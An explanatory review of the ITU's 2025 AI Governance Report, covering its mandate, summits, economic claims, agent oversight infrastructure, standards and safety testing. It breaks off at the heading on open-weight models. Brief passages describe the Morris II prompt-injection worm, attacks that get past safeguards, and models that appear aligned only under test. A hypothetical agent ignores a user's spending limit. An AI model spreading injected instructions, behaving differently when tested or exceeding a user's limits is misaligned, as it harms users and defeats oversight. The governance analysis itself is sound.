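# The ITU's Annual AI Governance Report 2025, "Steering the Future of AI"

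## What the report is and who wrote it

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, subtitled "Steering the Future of AI", is a free 90-page report from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology. The ITU, which also sets technical standards, published it in September 2025, about ten weeks after its AI conference in Geneva. "AI governance" here means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that direct how people build and use AI. Part I is a white paper in which a team at the University of Oxford surveys the state of AI governance around the world. Part II describes the AI Governance Dialogue, a one-day meeting of ministers, companies, researchers and civil society held at the conference on 10 July 2025.

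### What the ITU can and cannot do

The ITU dates from 1865 and has 194 member states, along with more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. ITU (2025) says that it coordinates the world's use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits, sets technology standards and tries to extend connectivity to places that lack it.

A technical standard is an agreed, usually voluntary specification for how a product or process should work or be tested. The ITU calls its standards Recommendations and has over 6,000 of them in force, on subjects such as broadband and optical transmission. ITU says they are not mandatory until states adopt them in national law. Compliance is high anyway, which ITU attributes to the standards' quality and to the fact that they let networks connect. The second reason may not apply very well to AI, because a company that ignores a standard on safety testing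 can still sell its model, whereas a telephone network that departs from the standard can no longer connect to other networks.

The ITU's mandate on AI is narrower than its report's title might suggest. It rests on *Resolution 214* (2022), which member states adopted in Bucharest at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the agency's highest decision-making body, which meets every four years. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* describes it as the ITU's first resolution specifically on AI. The resolution directs the agency, "within its mandate and core competencies", to work on AI related to telecommunications and other information and communication technologies. In practice, this means using AI to make networks more efficient and fostering the networks on which AI runs. Another clause tells the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies through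 the AI for Good platform, and the Geneva conference fits best under this clause. The resolution does not let the ITU regulate AI developers or bind states on AI.

USCIB, an American business association, was among those who wanted these limits. It had been wary of expanding the ITU's work programme into AI because it feared that badly scoped policy could stifle innovation. It supported a resolution about making telecommunications more efficient and more widely available. The agency's activities have nonetheless spread well beyond network engineering. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General's account of those activities to the ITU Council, groups them under "solutions and knowledge", "skills and capacity" and "standards and policy".

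Member states took up the question again in Doha in November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities they agreed, including the secure and interoperable use of AI, support for international AI standards, and help for developing countries in building AI skills. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. The ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users, so it is hard to tell from outside how much the formal mandate changed.

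The ITU has a treaty in its own field, the International Telecommunication Regulations, and governments disagreed before the Doha meeting about whether to reopen negotiations on it. It has no such treaty for AI. Its meetings usually produce something weaker than a treaty. Telecompaper's *ITU outlines digital policy priorities at Nassau forum* (2026) describes a typical case, a three-day policy forum that ended with five non-binding opinions. On AI, the ITU can bring people together, publish what they said and develop voluntary standards.

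### The summit and the date of publication

The AI for Good Global Summit is the ITU's AI conference in Geneva, and the 2025 edition ran from 8 to 11 July. The Swiss government co-convened it, and ITU names 53 UN entities as partners. The usual attendance figure, over 11,000 people from 169 countries, also includes a second event held that week. This was a high-level meeting marking 20 years of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development. Governance was only one part of the summit's programme, which also included sessions on standards for healthcare, food security and road safety, and on detecting deepfakes.

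The best available date for the report is 22 September 2025, from the Oxford Martin School's listing. Press coverage is consistent with that date, as Okonji (2025), in *Annual Governance Report Harps on Steering the Future of AI*, reported the release three days later. ITU's catalogue gives only the year, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists the report under 7 October. The final text was finished no earlier than August, because the foreword refers to a General Assembly resolution from that month, which created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate UN process that first met in July 2026.

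Both Oxford web pages describe the wrong document. They say the report covers networking, quantum technologies and smart mobility, in wording that matches the foreword of ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), a companion report on the summit's standards sessions. Okonji's article also mixes in findings about measuring AI's environmental impact from a third ITU publication.

### The Oxford white paper

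Sumaya Nur Adan led the drafting of Part I, "Themes and Trends in AI Governance". In the acknowledgments, ITU credits Miro Plueckebaum, Luise Eder and Shannon Hong with supporting her, and thanks Sam Daws and Marta Ziosi for their contributions. The foreword attributes the paper more loosely to Robert Trager and his team. Trager co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, and is also International Governance Lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the acknowledgments, ITU thanks him for advising on the Dialogue and moderating sessions, but does not list him among the drafters.

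The paper has six themes. The page counts below follow from ITU's table of contents.

1. **AI agents** (four pages): systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on other systems with little human direction.
2. **Socioeconomic impact** (five pages): jobs, productivity, and the divide between countries that are well placed to benefit from AI and countries that are not.
3. **International coordination** (three pages): global summits, regional partnerships and Track 2 diplomacy, meaning informal talks between non-officials on matters their governments cannot easily discuss.
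4. **Standards and best practices** (five pages): technical standards, ethical frameworks, certification, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave.
5. **Infrastructure and compute** (six pages): who has the computing power used to train and run AI models, what energy it takes, and where the chips come from.
6. **Safety and risk management** (eight pages): how developers and governments assess and reduce the risks of AI, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

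The last theme also covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and verification, which is one party's ability to confirm what another claims or does. A four-page annex of multilateral and national initiatives follows.

Safety gets the most room and international coordination the least, which is slightly surprising for a UN agency's paper on governance, although Part II partly makes up for this. The survey is also thin by design. It fits 24 subsections into 31 pages, so artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of intellectual work), existential risk and social resilience together get about a page. That is enough space to note a debate and point readers to it, but there is little left to settle anything.

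Part I is a literature review and reports no experiments or new data of its own. ITU's numbered notes have passed 200 by the section on verification near the end. The review's authority depends largely on the works it cites, so checking an important claim means reading the source in the note. For example, ITU says that only a handful of researchers work on rules for AI agents and that the field is "in its infancy", a judgement it quotes from an earlier publication.

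### The record of the meeting

Part II starts on page 39 and, with its annexes, takes up the remaining 52 pages. It has four chapters: the global context, the Ten Pillars, regional perspectives and case studies, and a look ahead to 2026. The Ten Pillars are ten principles that the meeting's co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France, used to sum up the Dialogue. The annexes include speeches by the ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, and by the President of Estonia, a message on behalf of Pope Leo XIV, and an informal poll of lunch guests.

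The acknowledgments don't list a drafter for this part. They are written on behalf of the ITU Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, which most likely wrote the account around the co-chairs' summary.

The two parts are less independent than their separate authorship suggests. Trager and his team advised the ITU on organising the Dialogue, and Trager moderated the lunch. Adan and Plueckebaum made suggestions to the organisers in calls and emails over several months. This is a normal way to prepare a conference, and it probably made this one better informed. But where the survey and the meeting record stress the same problem, their agreement is weak evidence that two separate groups reached the same view, because some of the same people helped choose what the meeting would discuss.

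### How far the ITU stands behind the contents

Formally, a statement in the white paper is not an ITU position, still less a position of 194 governments. In its disclaimer, the ITU says that the opinions, findings and conclusions "do not necessarily reflect the views of ITU or its membership", that it distributes the material without warranty, and that readers are responsible for interpreting it. International organisations routinely print such notices, so the disclaimer is no sign that the ITU doubted particular passages. Okonji's article accurately quotes the passage on agents as what "the report stated", but a reader could mistake the Oxford team's view for that of the UN agency.

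Bogdan-Martin's foreword is warmer. She calls the white paper "an excellent glimpse into the current state of play" and says that the Ten Pillars capture "the co-chairs' vision", but neither phrase commits the ITU to the contents. She then offers the report, and the co-chairs' conclusions in particular, as input to the UN's Global Dialogue. The ITU says more tentatively at the opening of Part II that the Ten Pillars "could serve as an input".

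The Ten Pillars have no legal force either. ITU presents them as a co-chairs' summary, a common format at UN meetings in which the chairs record, on their own responsibility, what they took from the discussion. No delegation has to accept the wording. By contrast, member states collectively adopted Resolution 214 at a conference, and it directs ITU's work. Nobody voted on the 2025 report or signed it, and no government has a duty to act on it.

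### What was new in 2025

The ITU had published one similar report before. *AI Governance Day* (2024) covers the first such event, held in Geneva on 29 May 2024, where 200 senior leaders attended the morning sessions. They discussed the state of AI governance and how it might evolve, how to implement governance frameworks, and how to secure inclusion and trust. Trager moderated that day too and wrote a preface to the report, in which he complained that AI principles had mostly stayed too abstract to apply.

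The 2024 document follows the order of the event: welcome speeches, a panel, the three themes with notes from the breakout groups, and a "governance pulse check". Scholl (2024), in *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance*, highlights the document's list of major national and multilateral initiatives up to the end of May 2024. The annex to the 2025 white paper contains a successor to that list.

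The 2024 report describes an "AI governance paradox": the technical tools for monitoring and checking AI systems lag behind the technology, as people often say law does, so a government may pass a rule and then have no good way to tell whether anyone obeys it. In 2025 the Oxford team expanded this argument and gave verification its own section.

The main addition in 2025 was the white paper, a survey of the policy landscape that comes first and takes up over a third of the pages. The 2024 report has some background on policy, but only within its account of the sessions, not in a separate survey with its own authors. The new title also adds the word "annual", which turned what had been the proceedings of a single day into the start of a series.

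## What the survey says about cooperation, the economy and AI agents

### Summits, informal talks and regional agreements

The Oxford team assesses international coordination differently in the chapter on the subject and in the executive summary. In the chapter, the team calls the series of global AI summits "the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance". In the summary, it says that global coordination is still limited to a handful of informal dialogues and regional initiatives. Both can be true if the summits produce little coordination, and the record of their most concrete promise suggests that this is the case.

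The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. At Seoul, sixteen developers of frontier models, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to red-team their models, to secure the model weights (the trained parameters) and, before the Paris summit, to publish their plans for handling severe risks. ITU reports that after that deadline the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a civil society project, found that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

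ITU doesn't say who made the tracker or how they graded the firms. Its note contains only the tracker's name, so a reader can't tell whether a firm "fell short" by publishing nothing or by publishing something weak. The count is therefore rough, but by it, ten of the sixteen firms had not fully kept a public promise with a fixed date. Because the commitments were voluntary, no government could penalise them for it.

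India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. According to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the summit drew attention to wider access to AI resources and to the digital divides within and between countries. ITU was right that the summits had become a recurring process, but their emphasis has changed since the 2023 meeting, which was called the AI Safety Summit. Some of the scientific work on safety now takes place separately in Singapore, which held expert exchanges in April 2025 and May 2026. The second produced Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an updated list of research problems that takes account of the spread of autonomous agents.

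The Oxford team is more hopeful about Track 2 diplomacy. American and Chinese experts have met repeatedly, for example in talks organised by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, and have used simulations and tabletop exercises to work through sensitive scenarios. ITU says that statements from such meetings, at Ditchley Park in 2023 and Beijing in 2024, called for coordinated action against misuse and loss of control, and that the talks "have informed" later official negotiations. That last claim is hard to check because the talks are private, which is part of their value. The best official result ITU lists is the November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing that humans, not AI, will control the launch of nuclear weapons. ITU classes it as a bilateral agreement and doesn't trace it to any particular dialogue.

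Other bilateral deals are more technical. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to run joint red-team exercises and share evaluation data, and Singapore and Canada later signed their own agreements with the UK. ITU also describes a plan by China and the South-East Asian and Gulf states for a joint data security framework. It also covers an African Union strategy under which 22 member states had begun drafting national strategies by April 2025.

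The only treaty devoted to AI among the multilateral agreements is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. ITU says the EU, the US and the UK have "endorsed" it. They had signed it, but signatories aren't bound by its terms until they also ratify it. The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI is voluntary and has more supporters, 49 jurisdictions by ITU's count.

The white paper's annex lists multilateral initiatives under 39 headings, from the African Union to the World Health Organization, and national measures from 20 countries. ITU calls the list indicative and dates it to June 2025. It is useful as an index, but it mixes binding law with draft bills, study groups and conference declarations, and a listed measure may not be in force. The only American entry is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump had already revoked in January 2025.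 The list of countries is also out of date. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that emerging economies accounted for more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024, and that more were in preparation in sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East.

### Growth, jobs, computing power and energy

Many of those newer strategies come from countries that worry about being left out of AI's benefits. How large those benefits will be is unclear, and the white paper's growth figures understate the disagreement. ITU contrasts a McKinsey estimate of $4.4 trillion a year in added productivity with a "much more conservative" MIT estimate of 0.7% annually. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is the source of the second figure, but it estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given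 amount of labour and capital, by at most about 0.7% over ten years, or roughly 0.07% a year. The white paper's annual figure is therefore about ten times too high. Other economists do arrive at a number close to the white paper's. WTO cites an estimate that AI could add 0.68 percentage points to productivity growth every year.

In a Stanford study that ITU summarises, workers felt positive about handing over 46.1% of their tasks to AI agents, even after considering the risk to their jobs. Their main reason was to free time for more valuable work. The Stanford team sorted tasks by whether workers want them automated and whether agents can do them, with a "red light" zone for tasks that agents can do but workers want to keep. The sorting is useful for deciding where to deploy agents first, but it doesn't predict how many jobs will be lost, since employers may automate a task whether or not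 workers want them to.

On the future of jobs, the ITU relies on a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and Faethm, which predates ChatGPT. The study predicted shortages of skilled people in technology, healthcare and green energy, and surpluses in routine work. More recent estimates focus more on office work and young people. *AI, Digitalisation and the Transformation of Jobs* (2026), a session record from the UN's labour agency, the ILO, reports that about one worker in four is exposed to AI, though only a small share of jobs is highly exposed to automation. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work* (2026) finds that more than a third of young workers are in occupations with medium to high exposure. "Exposed" means that AI could change the tasks in a job, so neither figure is a forecast of unemployment.

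Poorer countries are less exposed to generative AI, but this may not be an advantage. A joint ILO and World Bank study of 135 countries found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, even in low-income countries, while poor digital infrastructure limits how much those countries can benefit (eTrade for all, *New ILO–World Bank paper highlights uneven global impact of generative AI*). Disruption could therefore arrive before the productivity gains.

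The AI divide is starkest in computing power. Oxford researchers cited by ITU found that only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI, while more than 150 have none. American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations worldwide use for AI work. Internet access is a more basic gap. ITU records that the head of Smart Africa, speaking at the Geneva meeting, put the number of unconnected people at 2.6 billion. A year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a third of humanity was still offline, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

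Governments can respond by buying computing power for public use. ITU describes schemes in the US, the UK and India that give researchers or domestic companies cheaper access. It also notes that large technology firms may capture much of the benefit and that such plans are politically fragile. The UK, for example, cancelled a £900 million supercomputer. One pillar of the Geneva summary also addresses this problem.

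The white paper's energy figures are towards the high end. Citing the research organisation RAND, ITU says AI data centres would need about 21 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity in 2025, 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. The 2030 figure assumes that the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much less. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, will go from using 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Even at half load, 327 GW of capacity would use over 1,400 TWh a year. Growth is fast on any of these numbers. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' demand rose 17% that year, against 3% for electricity demand worldwide.

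One of the report's claims about energy use doesn't follow from its own figures. ITU imagines a billion people with ten AI agents each, every agent making 1,000 requests a day at 0.2 watt-hours per request. That comes to 2 TWh a day, or 2.5% of the world's daily electricity use of roughly 80 TWh. With 100 agents each, ITU says, demand would approach levels that "could rival the world's total current energy consumption". But that would take only 20 TWh a day, which is a quarter of the world's electricity use and about 5% of its energy use. Matching total energy use would take about 2,000 agents per person. The main uncertainty is the figure of 0.2 watt-hours, which is an estimate for a short chatbot exchange. An agent working through a long task may use far more per request.

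### Principles and infrastructure for AI agents

The white paper's description of what AI agents can do has dated quickly. Agents succeed at simple tasks and struggle with complex ones, according to the passage that Okonji quoted in September 2025. That was fair when it appeared. A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real paid freelance projects, and the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them. By mid-2026, however, the Singapore AI Safety Institute counted agents' growing capabilities and deployment among the past year's key developments in AI risk. This growth makes the governance problem that the Oxford team described more urgent.

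The law of agency sets out what someone acting for another person, such as an estate agent acting for a seller, may do and who is responsible for it. The person in charge can pay bonuses, monitor the agent and punish disloyalty. ITU points out that these remedies depend on people being able to understand the agent's actions and on decisions being made at human speed. An AI agent may act in ways people can't understand and make decisions faster than they can. Fines don't deter software, so any penalty has to fall on a person or company behind it.

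The Oxford team proposes three principles. Visibility means people can see what agents do and what went into training them. Liability means settling who is responsible for harm and how victims get redress. Inclusivity means that those affected by an agent, including workers, civil society groups and governments in the Global South, have a real say in how it operates.

Visibility is a good place to begin because, according to ITU, information about where and how companies deploy agents is poorly developed. Ozisik, Casper and Kolt, in *2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 leading agents from public information and emails with developers, and also found the field inconsistently documented. Forecasts of the number of agents are guesswork too. ITU writes of "what could quickly become billions" of agents, but *AI Agent Governance* (2025), a field guide it cites elsewhere on the same page, attributes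 such numbers to some industry leaders and makes them conditional on developers succeeding.

To put the principles into practice, ITU proposes an "agent-net", a layer of shared technical systems on top of today's internet, with three functions:

- **Attribution** attaches a persistent identifier and an "agent card" to every action, so that others can tell which agent acted.
- **Interaction shaping** uses real-time monitors and permission systems to pause or reverse risky behaviour.
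- **Harm remedy** relies on tamper-evident logs, records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, which a regulator or court can inspect after an incident.

ITU credits this scheme to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) by Alan Chan and colleagues, which is at best half right. That paper assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The three functions come from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan wrote with a partly different group. The white paper uses the three functions as headings, but most of the tools it lists under them come from the 2024 paper.

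This affects the third function most. In the 2025 paper, that function covers detecting and remedying harm, and its tools include ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. ITU moves reversal to the second function and leaves the third with only logs, which can help a victim prove a claim but don't return any money.

Inclusivity has no matching function. ITU says affected people should help decide which data the logs hold, who can search them and when agents may operate, and it suggests data trusts and oversight boards for this. Both ideas come from earlier work on data governance. ITU does not explain how, for example, a government with no AI data centres on its territory would get a seat on a board that oversees a foreign company's agents.

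### A wrong purchase

Shopping is a natural test for AI agents because the payment system was built for people. ITU notes that passwords, card numbers and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) are all designed for human users. The payment company Stripe has released tools that let a language model create single-use virtual cards, and Visa has announced pilots that connect shopping agents to its network. ITU also describes two new shared protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which let an agent deal with many services without a custom connection to each.

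Suppose Maria asks an agent to buy one ink cartridge for her printer and spend no more than €40. The agent orders a box of ten for a different printer, at €260.

With attribution, the order carries the agent's identifier, so the shop can see which company runs the agent and that it acts for Maria. The shop then knows that it isn't dealing with a card thief and whom to contact. Interaction shaping could prevent the loss. If Maria's €40 limit is built into the payment permission, the charge fails. If the limit is only in her instruction, a monitor might still flag the odd quantity and hold the order until she confirms it. If both safeguards fail, the log contains her instruction, the product page as the agent read it, and the order.

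If the log shows that the shop had listed the box under the wrong printer and that the agent ignored the price limit, everyone can agree on what happened but still not know who pays. A court might treat the agent like a human agent and hold Maria to a deal it appeared to have authority to make. Or it might blame the company that sold her the agent, the developer of the underlying model, or the shop for its faulty listing. ITU lists liability rules for misfiring agents among the things "still missing". The infrastructure supplies evidence, but legislators or courts still have to decide how to divide the loss.

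### Rewarding companies that keep logs

A company has a reason not to keep such a log, since the log may be the best evidence against it. The Oxford team proposes a safe harbour, a rule that would lower fines or reduce liability for deployers who record and disclose what their agents do. More deployers would then keep records, regulators would learn what agents are doing, and developers could go on experimenting without waiting for permission. ITU says that cybersecurity and health-data law offer precedents but names none. One is Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, which gives a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

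When a company's liability is reduced, someone else has to bear the loss. ITU says that the scheme would make harms "traceable and compensable", but if the safe harbour protects the company from Maria's claim, she will find it harder to get compensation, even though the harm is easier to trace. Lowering fines instead would avoid this, because fines go to the state. ITU mentions both options without choosing between them.

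Privacy is another difficulty, because a complete record of a personal agent's work would show what its user buys, reads and asks about, including medical and financial matters. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, includes monitoring methods for agents that balance oversight with privacy among its priorities for 2026. Keeping less data, or encrypting it until a court asks for it, would reduce the risk, but would also give regulators and civil society less immediate access than the "live audit trail" ITU wants them to have.

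Storing logs, securing them and answering requests for them also costs money. A small developer can't spread that cost over millions of users, as a large cloud company can, and may end up with neither the log nor the legal protection. That would conflict with ITU's wish to keep agent governance from becoming the domain of "a few cloud hubs in the Global North".

Finally, a log records what an agent did but may not show why. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen a harm, and ITU concedes that courts struggle to answer this when an opaque agent acts against its designer's intent. A safe harbour based on record-keeping alone could protect a company that carefully documented its agent's bad behaviour but did nothing about it. Legislators could fix that by requiring companies to act on what the logs show. On balance, the proposal is a sensible way to get information that regulators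 now lack, provided it reduces fines and does not limit victims' claims.

According to Digital Pakistan, the ITU launched a focus group at an AI for Good Summit to develop frameworks for keeping AI agents identifiable and under human oversight.

### When agents deal with other agents

Maria's case involves one agent, but the white paper warns that new dangers appear when many interact. Agents might secretly collude and distort a market, pass errors along a chain, or spread malicious instructions to one another. ITU's example of spreading malicious instructions is Morris II, a "worm" that researchers built in 2024 to show that a hostile prompt could make AI email assistants copy it and send it on. Current defences include sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can reach, and having one agent question another's answers. ITU calls these defences basic and wants standards for isolation, authenticated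 communication and incident response to make the whole system resilient, not only each model in it.

Morris II was a researchers' demonstration, so it proves that such an attack can work, but not how common such attacks are. Partnership on AI's priorities for 2026 support the general warning. They include secure protocols that cover what happens when agents are combined, and an agreed description of the value chain for governing agents as integrated systems, which is close to ITU's point about resilience.

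A team of agents could also fail without an attacker. People in groups sometimes check less because each assumes somebody else has done it, and agents might do the same. If Maria's agent had handed the order to a second agent for payment, each could have left the other to check the price limit. Authenticated messages would stop an impostor, but they wouldn't prevent this failure because both agents would be genuine. An identifier on each action would record which agent made a mistake. For a team, the agent card might also need to state which agent was responsible for catching it.

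## Standards, safety testing and verification

An AI agent's log is useful only if its contents follow an agreed standard and an outsider can check that it is genuine, and AI systems in general need similar standards and checks. A technical standard sets out what a developer should do, such as how to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology. A test result or certificate is evidence that one model, company or person met the standard on one occasion. Verification lets an outsider, such as a rival government, confirm that the developer ran the test on the model it later released. Hundreds of AI standards exist, but few schemes certify AI systems, and rivals who distrust each other have hardly any means of verification.

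### Who writes AI standards

The ITU shares this work with three other large bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, concentrates on ethics in its P7000 series, according to SESEC (2025), a European standardisation project in China. The ITU can approve technical standards through a fast online process, also according to SESEC, while standards that touch on regulation take a slower route in which member states review and approve the text.

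Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, counted 120 published AI standards and 130 in development in March 2025 (Lamanauskas, in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*). That November, ITU (2025) told a UN commission that the total had passed 470, nearly double the March total. The increase may partly reflect a broader definition of an AI standard. The work ITU described to the commission includes network management, signalling, spectrum monitoring and broadcasting, which fit the agency's mandate but have little to do with whether a frontier model is safe.

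ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the standard that matters most to AI companies. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) calls it the cornerstone of the field. A company that adopts it must show that it can assess and reduce risks, document its data and communicate clearly with customers, and independent auditors can check its compliance. The standard applies to how the company manages AI rather than to the models themselves, so a company can meet it and still release a model that behaves badly.

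The white paper discusses technical standards and ethical frameworks under separate headings, but an ethical principle needs a technical definition before anyone can test it. Anja Kaspersen of IEEE said in Geneva that ethics become operational when engineers translate values such as fairness into properties they can check. For example, *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI system carry a machine-readable label that includes one measure of fairness overall and one for subgroups. It also acknowledges that no definition of fairness is correct for all purposes, so the label would have to record which measure the developer chose, and people will still disagree about whether that choice was right.

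On 11 July 2025, the last day of the summit, the ITU, ISO and IEC held the International AI Standards Exchange, a day of sessions on new AI technology and the standards it needs. They also launched the AI Standards Exchange Database, which holds over 700 standards from the three organisations, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, according to ITU's *Building the AI future for all* (2025). The database should help with one of ICC's complaints, that standards bodies start new projects when a small change to an existing standard would do. But it is a catalogue, so a company that finds two overlapping standards still has to decide which to follow.

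### Testing systems and certifying people

ITU describes red-teaming as essential for AI in finance, healthcare and infrastructure. Testers might feed a model nonsensical prompts, try to bypass its safety rules, or look for bias and leaks of private data. The UK's AI Security Institute has released its testing platform, Inspect, so that people elsewhere can run the same evaluations. Shared tools make results easier to compare. But after the first UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, the Atlantic Council observed that governments, companies and researchers were increasingly developing their own testing methods, which makes comparison harder.

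Most of the certificates the white paper describes are for people. The Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner scheme, for instance, tests whether someone can design and deploy AI systems, and Microsoft and NVIDIA certify people who work with their products. These qualifications may improve the workforce, but they aren't evidence that any particular system is safe. The clearest example of accreditation for the use of AI is a healthcare programme that the American accreditor URAC planned to launch in late 2025.

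Progress since then looks slow, at least for robots and drones. Stefanello (2026) points out in *Building Independent Safety Assurance for AI in the Physical World* that aviation, nuclear power and rail each have a mature system of independent safety certification. No equivalent body certifies AI systems that act in open physical environments, such as delivery robots in a street.

### Are standards a flexible way to govern AI?

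Lamanauskas argues that law changes slowly, while technical standards can support a government's aims in an "agile, swift and flexible manner". Standards also work across borders more easily than laws do. Two countries with different AI laws can accept the same test, so a company doesn't have to repeat the work. For Wasi and colleagues, law determines what is acceptable, and standards determine how a company shows that it complies. As a precedent, they cite European data protection law, which many companies implemented with the help of ISO 27001, an existing security standard.

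They also note that the precedent is imperfect, because ISO 27001 covers a company's procedures, which are fairly stable, whereas an AI model may respond to a new prompt in a way that nobody saw during certification. Their second precedent, the software bill of materials, is more promising. It is a machine-readable list of a program's components, and it spread because the US government began to require it from suppliers. Governments buy a lot of AI, so they could also require suppliers to meet a safety standard without waiting for a treaty.

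ICC strongly favours standards but concedes that they are often set more slowly than AI develops. In the EU, officials prepared a code of practice for general-purpose models to serve until formal standards became available. ICC argues that standards for new technology can still be more responsive than regulation, and Wasi and colleagues propose writing them in modules so that experts could update one part without reopening the rest. These arguments are reasonable, but they only show that standards can be faster than law. A committee that needs two years to reach consensus may still finish after several generations of models have been released and replaced.

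Industry influence is harder to deal with because companies employ most of the people who understand the technology. Large firms can afford to send staff to years of meetings, and they may favour requirements they already meet. Wasi and colleagues warn that incumbents can capture a standard, tie it to their own tools, or make compliance too expensive for smaller firms. They recommend open procedures, free reference software and public infrastructure. ICC, which represents business, also acknowledges that some participants use standards projects to pursue policy or trade interests.

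ICC and its critics agree that standards can't replace government, but ICC would let regulators treat conformity with a standard as sufficient proof that a company has met a legal requirement. Chetty, who heads the institute Research ICT Africa, goes further in *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025), calling for mandatory national safety tests before a generative model reaches the public and for independent safety institutes to oversee enforceable safeguards. Chetty's approach is safer if industry plays a large part in writing the standard, because a government that accepts conformity as sufficient then lets companies help decide what the law requires of them.

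Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, an organisation based in Africa, told the summit that standard-setting has historically excluded developing countries and created barriers for their firms. She added that the people who design models often design the benchmarks for them too. A benchmark written in California may miss how a health chatbot fails in a Kenyan clinic. The ITU can reply that nearly every country is a member and that it runs training programmes, and its slower approval route gives governments a formal say. But a vote does little for a delegation that lacks engineers to assess the draft, and purely technical standards can take the fast route.

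### The evidence dilemma and the limits of testing

Theme 6 sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as mass unemployment or market concentration. Governments must decide how to respond to these risks before they understand them well. ITU calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may impose costly rules against a danger that never appears, but if it waits for strong evidence, the danger may arrive first.

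Better testing would ease the dilemma, but the ITU says current evaluations are often "spot-checks" that can't reliably rule out dangerous capabilities. Developers don't fully understand how their models work, and nobody can test every way people will use a general-purpose system. There are also few past incidents from which to estimate the odds of a rare disaster.

A spot-check can easily miss a rare failure that will occur often in public use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, and testers hold 1,000 conversations with it. They have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then has a million conversations with the model every day, about 100 of them will include a dangerous answer. Good testers do better by looking where they expect trouble, but they have to guess what the trouble will be.

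ITU adds that a model may appear aligned (pursuing the goals its developers intended) only because of the test conditions. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that attacks which hide instructions in a model's input were succeeding less often, but sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

### Safety cases

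The ITU proposes requiring safety cases. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in the setting where people will use it. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It would support the claim with tests run by biologists, and add that filters would block such help if the tests had missed something. A reviewer can then challenge each step. The main advantage is that the burden of proof moves to the developer. With ordinary testing, a model may go ahead because nobody found a problem, but in a safety case the developer has to explain why that is good evidence that there isn't one.

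At the summit, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, described the "frontier safety policies" that companies already had in 2025. In these policies, a company names a test result that would show it can't yet handle a model safely. If a model could help biology undergraduates make a weapon they couldn't otherwise make, for instance, the company might need tighter security and a reliable way to refuse such requests. Painter liked that safety work could then hold up further development, but he stressed that the policies were voluntary and that each company wrote its own.

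Legal requirements now apply to some of this work as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU AI Act, describes the company's approach to risk as informed by standards that include ISO 42001. So at least one leading developer already draws on a voluntary standard in responding to binding law.

A safety case depends on its evidence, much of which still comes from the limited tests described above. The developer also writes the argument and has a commercial interest in its conclusion, so a safety case would be much more convincing if somebody outside the company could reject it. ITU says that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough in the long term and that governments will probably have to intervene, which seems right. OpenAI itself supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

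### Open-weight models

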